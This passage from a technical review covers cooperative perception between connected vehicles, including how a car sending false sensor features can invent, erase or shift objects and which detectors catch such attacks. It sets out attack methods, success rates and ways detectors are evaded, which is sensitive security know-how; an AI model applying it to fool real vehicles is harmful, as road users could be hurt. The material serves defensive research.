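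*Diff-KD* (2026) reports that its robust method outperformed a car without collaboration on average across seven kinds of corruption, by 0.22 to 0.39 in AP on OPV2V and by 0.09 to 0.11 on DAIR-V2X. Sharing could still do harm in some scenes despite these average gains.

Calibration drift is harder to find in the published tests. Calibration is the record of where each sensor sits on its vehicle or pole and which way it points, and a knock or a loose bracket can make it wrong. *MSC-Bench* (2025) found that misaligned sensors reduce detection accuracy on a single vehicle, but this doesn't measure what happens when such a vehicle shares its data. Geometry suggests that the effect can be large. Take a roadside camera 7.5 m above the road that estimates distance from the point where an object touches the ground. For an object 50 m away, the line of sight points 8.5 degrees downwards. If the camera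 has tilted by half a degree without anyone noticing, the software uses 8.0 degrees and places the object at

$$\frac{7.5}{\tan 8.0^\circ} \approx 53\ \text{m},$$

about 3 m too far away, even if the unit's reported pose is perfect.

Connected vehicles can also make the same mistake at the same time. When Wang and colleagues put the same heavy fog on every camera, including the ego vehicle's, AP with sharing fell to 0.007. Vehicles trained on the same data can also fail together in clear weather. If that data contained few people on mobility scooters, cars on both sides of the street may miss one, and the second viewpoint adds little. The effect of these shared failures on a safety calculation depends on how often the vehicles fail at the same time.

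The literature probably understates all of these problems. *General Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes a strong bias towards publishing successes, with few studies of when collaboration makes results worse.

### Training for missing collaborators

If a network always receives good messages in training, it may neglect the car's own sensor data. One countermeasure is to delete messages at random during training. *Uncertainty-Driven Efficient Communication for UAV-Based Collaborative Perception* (2026) does this for drones, so that each one can still detect objects alone. *Send Less, Perceive More* (2026) deletes random parts of the collaborators' features and fills the gaps with a learned value, which prepares the network for lost packets. Li and colleagues drop entire sources when they train CoSel's predictor.

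In *Pragmatic Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception via Generative Communication Mechanism* (2025), accuracy usually drops only slightly when a collaborator leaves. On OPV2V-H, however, three collaborators had raised AP at IoU 0.7 only from 0.585 to 0.618, so there was little gain to lose.

Random deletion doesn't guarantee that sharing is never worse than driving alone. Let $x_e$ be the ego vehicle's data, $x_s$ the sender's, $f$ the network and $\ell$ its error on a scene. If training deletes the message with probability $p$, it minimises

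$$(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x_e,x_s))\big] + p\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x_e,\varnothing))\big].$$

Both terms are averages over the training scenes, so training can produce a network that makes large errors in a few scenes in return for small gains in many. The formula never compares the two results for the same scene. The second term also trains the network only for missing messages, but the network still merges messages that are late or affected by fog.

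Decision theory does offer a guarantee of sorts. If $U$ is the value of the outcome, $a$ the action and $s$ a message that costs nothing, then

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U\mid a,s]\Big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U\mid a],$$

because a decision-maker can always act as if the message had never come. But this assumes that the car knows exactly how reliable each message is, and a network trained on clean data doesn't. Even then, the inequality holds on average, and an accurate but unlucky message can still lead to a worse outcome on one particular day.

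### Falling back to the car's own sensors

The car can also keep a separate detector that uses only its own data and switch to it when the shared data look bad, but it needs a reliable way to tell when they are. Age is easy to check if the clocks agree, although VeriFuse's 300 ms limit was too long for one version of the system. Degraded content is harder to recognise. Wang and colleagues tested an alarm that compares the statistics of a collaborator's features with those of clean images. With V2X-ViT, it caught 98.6% of collaborator frames with heavy fog but only 4.2% of those with heavy motion blur.

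A stricter design keeps every object that the car's own detector found and only adds objects from collaborators, so no sharing error can make the car miss something it would have detected alone. CooperDrive applies the same principle to the car's speed, which shared objects can only reduce.

The car can still brake for an object that doesn't exist. Suppose it is travelling at 50 km/h and brakes at 6 m/s², and the driver 10 m behind takes one second to react and then brakes just as hard. The second car hits the first at a relative speed of 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h. In the V2Xverse tests of CoSel, the car was stationary or struck from behind in 19 of its 31 collisions with other road users. Li and colleagues don't attribute these collisions to false reports, but they show that slowing down or stopping isn't always safe, at least in a simulator.

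Switching back to the car's own sensors is itself dangerous if the car has used shared data to drive faster. In the earlier example, a car that can see only 15 m past a parked van must keep to about 39 km/h. Suppose a roadside unit reports that the area behind the van is free, so the planner allows 50 km/h. If the link fails just as the car reaches the van, the car must rely on its own sensors while still moving at 50 km/h. Slowing to 39 km/h at a moderate 3 m/s² takes one second and about 13 m. A child who steps out during that second may be hit at up to 35 km/h, whereas a car that had never had the link would have stopped in time.

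To rule this out, the planner has to keep the car slow enough to stop in time with only its own sensors, even if its collaborators report free road ahead. Shared data can then provide earlier warnings, but it can't let the car pass the van any faster.

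## What can a vehicle that sends false data do?

Fog, late messages and loose cameras cause errors more or less at random, so many of them affect objects that don't matter to the car's next move. A dishonest sender can choose which object to send false data about, and when. Researchers call it data fabrication when an authorised participant sends false perception data. Digital signatures, the standard protection for messages between vehicles, do not prevent it.

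### What a signature proves

Before a car can take part, an organisation called a certificate authority approves it and issues it with certificates. Each certificate links a public key, a long number that anyone may know, to permission to send certain kinds of message. The car keeps the matching private key secret and uses it to compute a signature, commonly 64 bytes long, from the exact contents of each message. The receiver checks this signature with the public key, and checks the certificate using the authority's own signature on it. If anyone changes a single bit of the message on the way, the signature check fails.

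If a car always used the same certificate, anyone with a few radio receivers could follow it through a city. Cars therefore carry many short-lived certificates, called pseudonyms, which contain no name or number plate, and switch between them regularly. The authorities can trace a pseudonym back to a car, but a receiving car can confirm only that some approved vehicle sent the message and that nobody altered it.

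A receiver that checks a message's signature doesn't learn whether the data in it are true. Suppose a car has a clear view of a pedestrian behind a van, but someone has altered its software to report the area as free. The car signs the report with its real key, and the receiver's check succeeds. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) explain in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* that the attacker changes the data before the protocol software packs them into a message, so the protocol's protection starts too late to prevent the attack.

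If several of a dishonest car's pseudonym certificates are valid at once, as in the US design, it could sign as several vehicles. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *GLST* that several malicious senders can make one another's false features look consistent, which misleads checks that rely on agreement.

The attacker in these studies usually controls one connected car, either their own or one whose software has been compromised without its owner's knowledge. They can change anything that car computes or sends, and can receive messages from nearby cars. They can't break the cryptography, alter other cars' messages or tamper with the software of the victim, called the ego vehicle. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also includes attackers who alter messages on the radio link. A signature check should expose those changes, so an attacker who controls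 a connected car is harder to defend against.

Most studies also assume that the attacker knows the victim's perception network. This is plausible with feature sharing, because if connected cars have to run the same network, anyone who controls one of them has a copy.

### From general damage to chosen targets

In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) had one car in each group alter the feature maps it shared, to make the receiver's detections as wrong as possible. The changes were too small to stand out. Changes computed with knowledge of the network affected the detections, but random noise of the same size did not. The receiving car ran V2VNet on simulated lidar data.

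| Cars in the group | AP at IoU 0.7, honest | AP at IoU 0.7, one attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.822 | 0.076 |
| 4 | 0.899 | 0.523 |
| 6 | 0.929 | 0.762 |

In the original V2VNet tests on similar data, a car that used no shared data scored 0.685. With two or four cars, the attack therefore left the victim worse off than if it had ignored the other cars' data.

Honest cars weaken the attack because V2VNet averages the messages it receives. If a receiver averages $N$ feature maps and one of them contains an error $\delta$, the average contains only $\delta/N$. Adding attackers strengthens the attack, and three working together in a group of six lowered AP to 0.351.

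The attack worked well only when the attacker knew the victim's network. When Tu and colleagues prepared it on a separately trained network of the same design, AP fell only from 0.822 to 0.813, because the two networks used their feature channels differently. Training the second network to imitate messages overheard from the victim strengthened the attack, but AP still fell only to about 0.72.

The attack was also conspicuous. When Zhang and colleagues reproduced it, it added an average of 56 false boxes to each lidar frame, some off the road or facing against the traffic. It seldom deceived the victim about a particular place, making a nonexistent vehicle appear there in 22% of attempts and hiding a real one in 14%.

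Their own attacks tried to invent or erase an object at a chosen place less than 30 m from the victim. They used 300 simulated scenarios for each aim, with three to five connected cars. An invention succeeded if any reported box overlapped the chosen place, and an erasure succeeded if none did. The table gives the success rates for the three kinds of fusion.

| What the cars share | Vehicle invented | Vehicle erased |
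|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature maps | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Object lists | 98.7% | 0.3% |

An attacker can easily invent a vehicle in a shared object list by adding an entry. It can almost never erase a vehicle that an honest car is reporting, because leaving the vehicle out of one list doesn't remove it from the others. If only the attacker can see the vehicle, leaving it out makes the receiving car no worse off than if the attacker had sent nothing. Feature maps lack this protection, because the attacker's values can cancel the evidence from honest cars in the same cell of the merged map.

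Outside the target area, these attacks lowered average precision (AP) by less than four percentage points in every case. AP is therefore a poor indicator of an attack, because erasing one car hardly changes it. Pedestrians were easier to erase than vehicles, since they reflect few lidar points and the detector gives them lower confidence scores.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their attacks on data from three real Lincoln MKZ cars fitted with lidar, satellite positioning and C-V2X radios. They drove the cars through eight staged five-second scenes at Mcity, a test site in Michigan, and ran the attacks on the recordings afterwards, so no car was attacked while driving. The feature attack made a nonexistent target appear in 92% of the 400 frames and hid a real one in 95%.

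Researchers fed the results of two scenes to Apollo, Baidu's automated driving software. In one, the victim was turning right on a green light, and a fake vehicle made Apollo stop. In the other, the victim was pulling out of a parking place while a car approached from behind. The attack on raw data erased that car from the first 45 of 50 frames. When the car reappeared, it was too late to avoid it, and Apollo reported a collision.

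### Erasing an object in plain view

Averaging vehicles' features dilutes false data, but in attention-based fusion a sender's own features help determine how much weight its data gets. *From Threat to Trust* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called SOMBRA that exploits this by sending false features designed both to hide an object and to increase the attacker's weight.

The softmax formula shows why this defeats dilution. If 50 cars have equal scores for a cell, each gets 2% of the weight. If one sender's score is higher than the others by 6, its weight becomes

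$$\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+49} \approx 0.89,$$

and the 49 others share the remaining 11%.

On simulated OPV2V recordings, the SOMBRA attack made the victim miss a chosen object in its own line of sight in 99.6% of frames with AttFuse, 99.1% with CoAlign and 78% with Where2comm. An earlier attack limited to equally small changes did so in 15%, 1% and 3%. The SOMBRA attacker saw only the victim's messages, not those of the other cars. With AttFuse, average precision at IoU 0.5 was 0.90 under attack and 0.91 without it.

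In a simulated traffic jam with 50 connected cars, SOMBRA's other mode, which tries to hide every object, made AttFuse miss 99% of the objects. AttFuse missed 40% even without an attack, partly because it gave each honest car so little weight. The result shows that attention doesn't protect a large group, but the attack didn't cause all of the misses.

Mixing different networks doesn't reliably protect vehicles either. Wang, Liu and colleagues attacked systems that translate between makers' features, again to erase objects. With HEAL, AP at IoU 0.5 on OPV2V-H fell from 0.866 to 0.200, below the 0.748 that Lu and colleagues had measured for a lidar car on its own. With STAMP, it fell from 0.899 to 0.063. These are worst cases, because the attacker had prepared the attack on the same family of system as the victim's. But every maker that joins HEAL receives the fusion network, so many people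 would have access to it.

CodeFilling held up better under the same attack, with an AP of 0.709. It sends codebook numbers to save radio capacity, and this also limits an attacker to the entries in a fixed table. Even when Wang and colleagues let the attacker put any entry in any cell, AP fell no lower than 0.686.

A vehicle can also send false data to slow the victim's computer. *CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) increased the processing time of shared perception more than 90-fold on a vehicle testbed, to over three seconds per frame. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 42 m in three seconds.

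### False data in blind spots

If an attacker erases a car in plain view, the merged result contradicts the victim's own sensors, and software can check for that. The attack in *Pretend Benign* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid this contradiction. The attacker sends features that agree with the victim's where the victim has a good view, and puts most of the false evidence where the victim sees little or nothing, which is also where an honest collaborator is most useful.

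The original attack needed full knowledge of the victim's network. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement by preparing the attack on five other networks. The table gives AP at IoU 0.5 for a victim running V2VNet. The second row is the AP the victim would get if it rejected the attacker and kept any honest collaborators.

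| Condition | OPV2V (simulated) | V2XSet (simulated) | V2V4Real (road) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Attacker rejected | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Attack, network known | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Attack, network unknown | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Fast attack, network unknown | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.35 |

The fast version of the attack takes 40 to 56 ms per message, which fits between two lidar frames, while the other versions take at least a second. All of them lower the victim's accuracy far below what it would reach by ignoring the attacker. On V2V4Real, which has only two cars, the victim scored slightly better alone than with an honest partner, so using shared data in that test exposed it to a large loss of accuracy with no benefit.

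The "network unknown" condition is milder than it sounds, because the attacker had practised on the victim's encoder design and on its fusion method, though never on the two together. The six networks in the study combine two encoder designs with three fusion methods, and each test left one combination out of the attacker's practice. The results are still a marked change from 2021, when attacks on unfamiliar networks achieved little.

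Some methods for saving radio capacity may make blind spots more vulnerable. Where2comm's request map gives priority to them, and He and colleagues argue that a malicious sender's features there are more likely to be sent and to receive a high weight, while the victim has less other data to compare them with. However, SOMBRA was least effective against Where2comm, so Where2comm's vulnerability depends on what the attacker is trying to do.

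Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, doubt that blind-spot attacks do much harm, because hidden areas tend to be far away. In the example they examined, the nearest false detection was more than 20 m from the victim. The earlier study by Zhang and colleagues supports this view, as the honest cars' sensors together covered 95.6% of the area within 30 m of the victim. But that figure comes from a simulation with several connected cars. With one connected car on a street of parked vans, much of the pavement is hidden, and the victim would have good reason to brake for a false pedestrian 15 m ahead.

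### Moving a real car by half a metre

Zhang, Zhang and Mao shift the reported position of a real vehicle near the victim. Even if the victim's own sensors have a clear view of that vehicle, a small shift looks like an ordinary measurement error. If a car 2 m wide appears 0.5 m too far to one side, the intersection over union (IoU) of the false and true boxes is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. A test at the common threshold of 0.5 would count the false box as correct.

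The first experiment tested whether an attacker could control the reported position in a single frame. In 300 simulated cases and 200 from the road data set V2X-Real, the attacker tried to shift a box by 0.5 to 2 m in a random direction. An attack counted as successful if the reported box overlapped the intended false box with an IoU above 0.5. In simulation, the attack succeeded in 75% of cases with AttFuse, 93% with CoBEVT and 94% with V2VNet. It succeeded in 76% of the road cases. Some of these successes required little shift, because a true box can already overlap enough with a false box half a metre away to count. A weaker attack that left the average overlap unchanged still succeeded in 14% of cases with AttFuse.

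#### How small errors grow

One shifted box rarely changes what a car does. The danger comes from the later stages, which use several frames to estimate how each vehicle is moving. Suppose a neighbouring car is driving parallel to the ego vehicle. The lanes are 3.5 m wide and both cars are 1.8 m wide, so there is a gap of 1.7 m between their sides. Over an interval $\Delta t$ of 0.2 s, the neighbour's reported position drifts towards the ego vehicle by $\delta$ = 0.5 m. Taken literally, that is a sideways speed of 2.5 m/s. A tracker smooths its measurements, so suppose it adopts only a fraction $g$ = 0.4 of this speed. If the prediction stage extends the movement over a time $T$ of two seconds, the error is

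$$e = \delta + g\,\frac{\delta}{\Delta t}\,T = 0.5 + 0.4 \times 2.5 \times 2 = 2.5\ \text{m}.$$

The neighbouring vehicle now appears to be cutting in, although it has not moved sideways. An unintentional error that drifted in the same way, such as a growing heading error, would have the same effect.

In the tests with several frames, Zhang, Zhang and Mao limited the shift to 0.5 m per frame. The error in the tracked position grew to about 1.4 m, and the average error in the predicted path to about 3 to 5 m. They counted a case as dangerous if the prediction brought the other vehicle within 3 m of the victim, a distance that would trigger emergency braking in common driving software. Dangerous cases occurred in 19% to 50% of the simulated scenes, depending on the fusion method and on what the attacker knew about the prediction stage, and in 7% to 11% of the road recordings, or three to five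 of about 45 scenes.

#### Closed-loop results

Zhang, Zhang and Mao also ran the attack in the CARLA simulator. The victim car continuously detected and tracked objects, predicted their motion and controlled its own speed. The only other connected car was the attacker.

In 12 runs, the attacker's false data made a vehicle in the next lane appear closer to the victim's lane. The victim braked on a clear road in nine of them. On average it lost 11.7 km/h, about half its speed, within a second, a deceleration of 3.3 m/s² that is firm but well short of an emergency stop. In the worst case it slowed from 22 to 6.5 km/h.

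In ten other runs, a stopped vehicle partly blocked the victim's lane, and the attacker's false data made it appear to be out of the way. In four of these runs, the victim braked late, and the time left before a collision fell from 2.6 s to less than 1.5 s. In the worst case, the victim was still driving at 22 km/h with 0.1 s left.

Because there were so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 43% to 95% for needless braking and 12% to 74% for late braking. The set-up favoured the attacker because there was no honest third car whose features could move the box back towards its true position. In the single-frame tests, nearby honest cars reduced the shift slightly but did not prevent it. However, the low speeds probably made the consequences look milder than they would be on a main road.

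### How realistic the attacks are

The assumption that attackers know the perception network is strong but plausible. Wang, Muller and colleagues note that makers may have to share networks so that their cars can work together, and that an attacker could extract one from a car's hardware or a software update, or get it through a supplier. An attacker who has taken over a connected car has already done much of the work of extracting its network. The 2026 results on unfamiliar networks also suggest that attackers now have less need to know the network.

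Computing power does little to limit an attacker either, because several of the attacks run within one lidar cycle on graphics processors like those in research vehicles. Poor radio conditions do make attacks less successful. When Zhang and colleagues dropped 10% of messages at random, the success rate fell by 10 to 20 percentage points but stayed above 60%. None of these tests reproduced the congested radio channel described earlier, which would delay an attacker's messages as much as an honest vehicle's.

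Shifting a vehicle also works only if there is a suitable one close to the victim, and the attacker has to guess how the victim will respond. Zhang, Zhang and Mao tested only cars with separate tracking and prediction stages. An end-to-end planner that has learned to ignore shared features, as may happen on V2Xverse, would probably ignore false ones too.

Most of the evidence comes from simulation, and the rest from recordings and test vehicles. None of these studies involved attacking a car in service. Zhang, Zhang and Mao state that they used only simulated and research data, and that the academic software they tested may lack the protections in commercial systems. Someone may have tried such an attack on the road, but there are few targets so far, because V2X is still rare and the attacks on feature maps don't work on the object lists in standard messages.

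## Can false features be detected before the car acts on them?

Because a valid signature doesn't show that a message is true, the ego vehicle needs a separate test of the content. Researchers have proposed tests that compare the message with other senders' data, with the ego vehicle's own sensors or with earlier frames. A test's detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of attack-free data it flags. The detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a test that flagged 5% of all messages at random would score 5% on both.

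False alarms make the car ignore useful data. *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception* measured this effect on V2X-Sim, a simulated data set. Random noise in one collaborator's features lowered AP at IoU 0.5 from 0.948 to 0.941. Two checks that suppressed suspicious collaborators lowered AP to 0.815 and 0.737, mostly by suppressing honest ones. Random noise is a weak attack, but the lost accuracy matters because most cars will meet no attacker on most days.

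### Agreement among random groups of senders

ROBOSAC, from 2023, searches for a group of collaborators that contains no attacker. The ego vehicle first detects objects with its own sensors. It then picks some collaborators at random, merges their features with its own and decodes the result into a second list of objects. If the two lists are similar enough, it uses that group. Otherwise it tries another random group.

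With $c$ collaborators, $k$ attackers and groups of $s$, the chance that a group is clean and the number of draws needed to find a clean one with 99% probability are

$$p = \binom{c-k}{s}\Big/\binom{c}{s}, \qquad N = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

If two of four collaborators are attackers, the chance $p$ that a random group of two contains no attacker is 1/6, and the number of draws $N$ is about 26. Each draw requires running the fusion network and decoder again. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 5 to 10 runs per frame with five cars, and as many as 46 in one frame.

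ROBOSAC works against attacks that damage the whole scene. When He and colleagues let one attacker do as much damage as it could, AP at IoU 0.5 was 0.04 without a defence and 0.74 with ROBOSAC. But its similarity score, the number of matching boxes divided by the number of distinct boxes in the two lists, changes little when an attacker adds or erases one object. If an attacker erases one car out of 20, the score is 19/20 = 0.95, well above a common threshold of 0.3. Honest collaborators can also fail the test. If the ego vehicle sees five cars and its collaborators add twelve hidden ones, the score is 5/17 = 0.29, and the ego vehicle rejects the group and loses the twelve extra detections.

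### Conflicts between maps of free and occupied space

CAD, also from 2023, compares what cars report about each place instead of comparing whole object lists. Each car removes the ground from its lidar points and groups the remaining points into objects. It marks the ground under each object as occupied, the ground between itself and the nearest object in each direction as free, and everything else as unknown. The cars broadcast these maps as compact outlines and include each object's motion so that receivers can shift the maps to a common time.

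The ego vehicle then checks for places that one car marks as free and another as occupied, and for mismatches between the combined map and the boxes detected from the fused features. A box on free ground suggests an invented vehicle, and an occupied patch without a box suggests an erased one. In its developers' simulated tests with false features, CAD flagged 80% of invented vehicles and 43% of erased ones, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%.

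CAD has to ignore small conflicts because maps from honest vehicles never match exactly. Zhang, Zhang and Mao used a threshold of about 2.7 m². Shifting a 4.5 m long car sideways by 0.5 m creates a conflict of 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25 m², so CAD misses it. When they shifted vehicles by 0.5 to 2 m, CAD caught 47% to 73% of the full attacks in simulation but only 21.5% on road recordings, where the maps conflicted even without an attacker.

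### Distance between feature maps

Three defences examine the features themselves. One of them, LUCIA, comes from the same paper as the SOMBRA attack. It measures the distance between every pair of feature maps. The further a sender's map is from the others, the less weight LUCIA gives that sender in the attention step.

MADE runs two tests on each collaborator. One measures how much the detected boxes change when the ego vehicle merges that collaborator's features. The other uses a network trained to reconstruct the feature differences that honest collaborators produce, and treats a large reconstruction error as suspicious. MADE compares both results with values recorded from honest collaborators.

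Hu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *CP-Guard+*, subtract the collaborator's feature map from the ego vehicle's and pass the difference to a trained classifier. They built 42,200 labelled examples from V2X-Sim with five kinds of attack, none of them aimed at a chosen object. When attacks could change each feature value by up to 0.25, the classifier caught 97% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 0.09%. When the limit was 0.1, it caught about 56% of the two simplest attacks, and only 29% of one of these when that attack was missing from the training data. Hu and colleagues did not test the classifier against attackers who adapt to it.

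On a server with research-grade graphics processors, CP-Guard+ typically processed 70 frames a second (14 ms per frame), compared with 57 (18 ms) for MADE and 21 (48 ms) for ROBOSAC.

The ranking by accuracy is less certain. With two attackers on V2X-Sim, ROBOSAC reached an AP of 0.40 at IoU 0.7 in tests by Hu and colleagues and 0.63 in tests by Yu and colleagues, although both teams averaged the cars' features. Each team ran its competitors' methods itself.

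Comparing whole maps also makes false features hard to detect, because they change so few locations. A feature map in the tests by Zhang, Zhang and Mao has about 140,000 locations, and shifting one vehicle changes about 50 of them. Even if those 50 differed 20 times as much as usual, the average distance would rise by less than 1%. LUCIA's trust scores changed by less than 0.02.

### Keeping a record of each sender

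MATE, from 2025, collects evidence over time. In a simplified version, each sender starts with one point for and one point against. Every report that matches what other cars observe adds a point for, and every contradiction adds a point against. Trust is the share of points in favour. Suppose an attacker reports on 30 objects and lies about one of them for ten frames. Its trust is

$$\frac{1+290}{2+300} \approx 0.96,$$

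higher than that of an honest car that makes mistakes about 5% of the time.

*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SABER, a method that keeps separate records for individual objects. In the example, the false object's record would score 1/12, or about 0.08, and SABER flags a sender below 0.1. Opening a record for every object would produce many false alarms, so SABER first keeps a running total for each pair of sender and object, and opens a record only when the total passes a limit. A contradiction adds to the total, and an agreement subtracts from it. If honest cars contradict the others in 5% of frames and the system looks for senders that do so in 50%, a contradiction adds ln(0.5/0.05) = 2.3 and an agreement subtracts ln(0.95/0.5) = 0.64. Four agreements cancel one honest mistake, while the total for a persistent lie quickly passes the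 limit.

SABER then opens a record for that object and compares the sender's reports only with evidence from the other cars, so that a sender can't support its own claim. The sender's lowest record limits its overall trust. When cars share features, the ego vehicle first decodes each sender's features separately to get an object list from each.

Liu and colleagues tested the methods on simulated OPV2V scenes with three to five cars. One attacker used false features to erase or invent a single object for ten frames, or about one second.

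| Method | Attacker flagged, object erased | Attacker flagged, object invented | Honest cars flagged before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC | 4% | 2% | 0 to 3% |
| LUCIA | 30% | 27% | 25 to 27% |
| MATE | 95% | 34% | 22 to 28% |
| SABER | 86% | 88% | 0 to 1% |

LUCIA did no better than chance here, but it caught 91% of SOMBRA attackers with a false-alarm rate of 3%, because SOMBRA changes the whole feature map. MATE caught most erasures but also flagged about a quarter of honest cars. SABER has the best balance, but an attack can end before it reacts if the attack lasts only one or two frames or keeps changing its target. SABER's records also depend on recognising the same sender again, so a car that switches to a new pseudonym certificate would start with a clean record.

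### Checking the objects that matter to the plan

PoseGuard, which Zhang, Zhang and Mao designed to counter their own attack, checks for small false shifts in the positions of real vehicles. It first selects the objects that affect driving, for example by moving an object's box by 0.5 m and checking whether the predicted paths would then conflict. It then compares each selected object's box from the fused features with the one from the ego vehicle's own sensors. Where the two differ, it extracts each sender's features around the object and measures the distances between the senders' features. An unusually large distance raises an alarm. The check takes less than 5 ms.

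The next table gives the detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate for attacks that moved a vehicle by at most 0.5 m per frame. These rates are for PoseGuard's third step alone, assuming the first two had selected the right object.

| Method | Simulated scenes | Road recordings |
|---|---|---|
| CAD | 5 to 13% | 6 to 7% |
| LUCIA | 5 to 9% | 4% |
| MADE | 7 to 8% | 6% |
| PoseGuard | 58 to 84% | 49 to 53% |

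The three older methods performed close to the 5% expected from random flagging. In a separate test on single frames, ROBOSAC and MATE caught at most 5%. PoseGuard also flagged the attack in all 22 closed-loop runs. However, at ten checks a second, a 5% false-alarm rate means a false alarm about every two seconds for each object that reaches the last step.

PoseGuard mainly detects amplification, in which an attacker multiplies its feature values by up to three to outweigh those from honest cars. It caught only 9% to 15% of single-frame attacks that didn't use amplification. Zhang, Zhang and Mao argue that such attacks shift objects less reliably. This is true in simulation, where the attack's success rate against AttFuse fell from 75% to 42% without amplification, but on road recordings it fell only from 76% to 58%. An attacker who knew about PoseGuard could accept the lower success rate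 to make detection less likely.

### When several senders lie

Most of these defences assume that the ego vehicle's own data is reliable or that most senders are honest. PRBI, the pseudo-random Bayesian method by Yu and colleagues, uses the previous frame as its reference. In normal traffic, about 80% of objects match from one frame to the next, but under the attacks tested, the share rarely exceeded 30%.

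For each frame, PRBI splits all the cars, including the ego vehicle, into two groups. It merges each group's features and checks whether the result resembles the previous frame. Every car in a group that passes gets a point. If a share $\eta$ of all these checks passes, the estimated number of attackers is

$$m = \log_2\frac{1}{\eta},$$

so if a quarter pass, the estimate is two. PRBI puts the most suspicious cars in one group for the next frame and repeats this until the estimate settles.

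With five cars, PRBI found every attacker within about two to four frames, even when four of the five were attackers. It wrongly flagged at most 6% of honest cars and ran 2.5 checks per frame on average, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC. With 15 cars it took about 100 frames to settle, and with 20 cars it took up to 500 frames, or 50 seconds at ten frames a second.

PRBI assumes that the first frame is correct and that an attacker never belongs to a group that passes. A car that sends false features only occasionally breaks the second assumption. The tested attacks disrupted the whole scene, but an attack that erased only one car out of 20 would leave the frames similar enough to pass.

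GLST, by He and colleagues, assumes an honest ego vehicle and several attackers. It combines three trust signals: how far the sender's whole feature map is from the ego vehicle's, how far apart the two are in areas where the ego vehicle is uncertain, and how similar their spatial patterns are. Senders with low trust get less weight in the merged map. He and colleagues tested GLST with Where2comm on OPV2V, against the "Pretend Benign" attack, which hides false evidence in blind spots. The table gives AP at IoU 0.5.

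| Defence | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| ROBOSAC | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| LUCIA | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| GLST | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

LUCIA's performance collapses when a second attacker joins, because the two false maps resemble each other. GLST performs much better, but the attackers in this test worked independently, so the test provides no direct evidence about collusion. At IoU 0.7, GLST scored 0.61 with one attacker and 0.50 with four. A car using only its own sensors scored 0.602 in the original OPV2V tests, so ignoring the other vehicles' data might have worked as well.

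#### Two colluding cars out of three

Suppose a van hides a pedestrian from the ego vehicle, and three collaborating cars can see the pavement behind it. Car A is honest and reports her. Cars B and C collude and report free ground, so a majority vote rejects car A's correct report 2 to 1.

More refined methods can fail in the same way. For example, a rule might compute each vehicle's average feature distance from the others, divide it by the largest such average, and subtract the result from one to get a trust score. Suppose the "object" value in her cell is 1 for A and 0 for B, C and the ego vehicle, which has no view of the cell. A's average distance is 1, while B's and C's are 1/3, so A gets a trust score of 0 and B and C, which sent false features, get 0.67 each. The rule has treated the ego vehicle's lack of a view as agreement with B and C.

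SABER judges car A by the reports of cars B and C, which both contradict A, so A loses trust. It judges B by the reports of A and C, which cancel out, so B loses none. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a conflict can remain ambiguous when only one honest car has a view.

Changing the voting rule only changes which kind of false data is easier to get accepted. The next table shows how many of three collaborators that can see the area must send false data for an attack to succeed.

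| The ego vehicle brakes if | Liars needed to make it brake for nothing | Liars needed to hide a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| any collaborator reports her | 1 | 3 |
| at least two report her | 2 | 2 |
| all three report her | 3 | 1 |

The possibility of collusion should also change how the car interprets the vote. Suppose a pedestrian was as likely to be there as not before the messages arrived, and each honest car is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. If one car reports a pedestrian and B and C report none, the probability that she is there is 10%. A 1% chance that B and C are colluding to report the opposite of the truth raises that probability to 18%, though either figure is a good reason to slow down.

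### Places that only one sender can see

All of these comparisons need two views of the same place, but sharing is most useful where only one connected vehicle has a view. Neither CAD nor SABER can check a claim about a place that no honest car observes. PoseGuard's second step works only if the ego vehicle has detected the object itself.

While few cars are connected, a second vehicle will rarely be available to confirm a report. *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception* cites a measurement that about 6% of vehicles on one large road corridor were connected. Suppose ten other vehicles can see behind the van, and each has a 6% chance of being connected. There is then a 54% chance that none is connected, a 34% chance that exactly one is, and a 12% chance that two or more are. So when the ego vehicle receives a report, about three times out of four no other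 connected vehicle can confirm it.

A roadside unit could often provide the second view. In the same study, a trust score based on agreement with the roadside unit ranked an honest partner above a corrupted one 78.5% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a score based on the ego vehicle's own view. Guessing would give 50%. Errors in the ego vehicle's pose also didn't make the roadside score less accurate. But an attacker who controlled the roadside unit would control the reference used to score the other vehicles.

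The ego vehicle can also use what it saw earlier. If it watched a pedestrian walk behind the van and nobody has come out, it can keep assuming she is there even if every collaborator reports that the space is empty. If nobody has walked behind the van, a report of a pedestrian there is less credible, although she may have stepped out of the van or been there all along.

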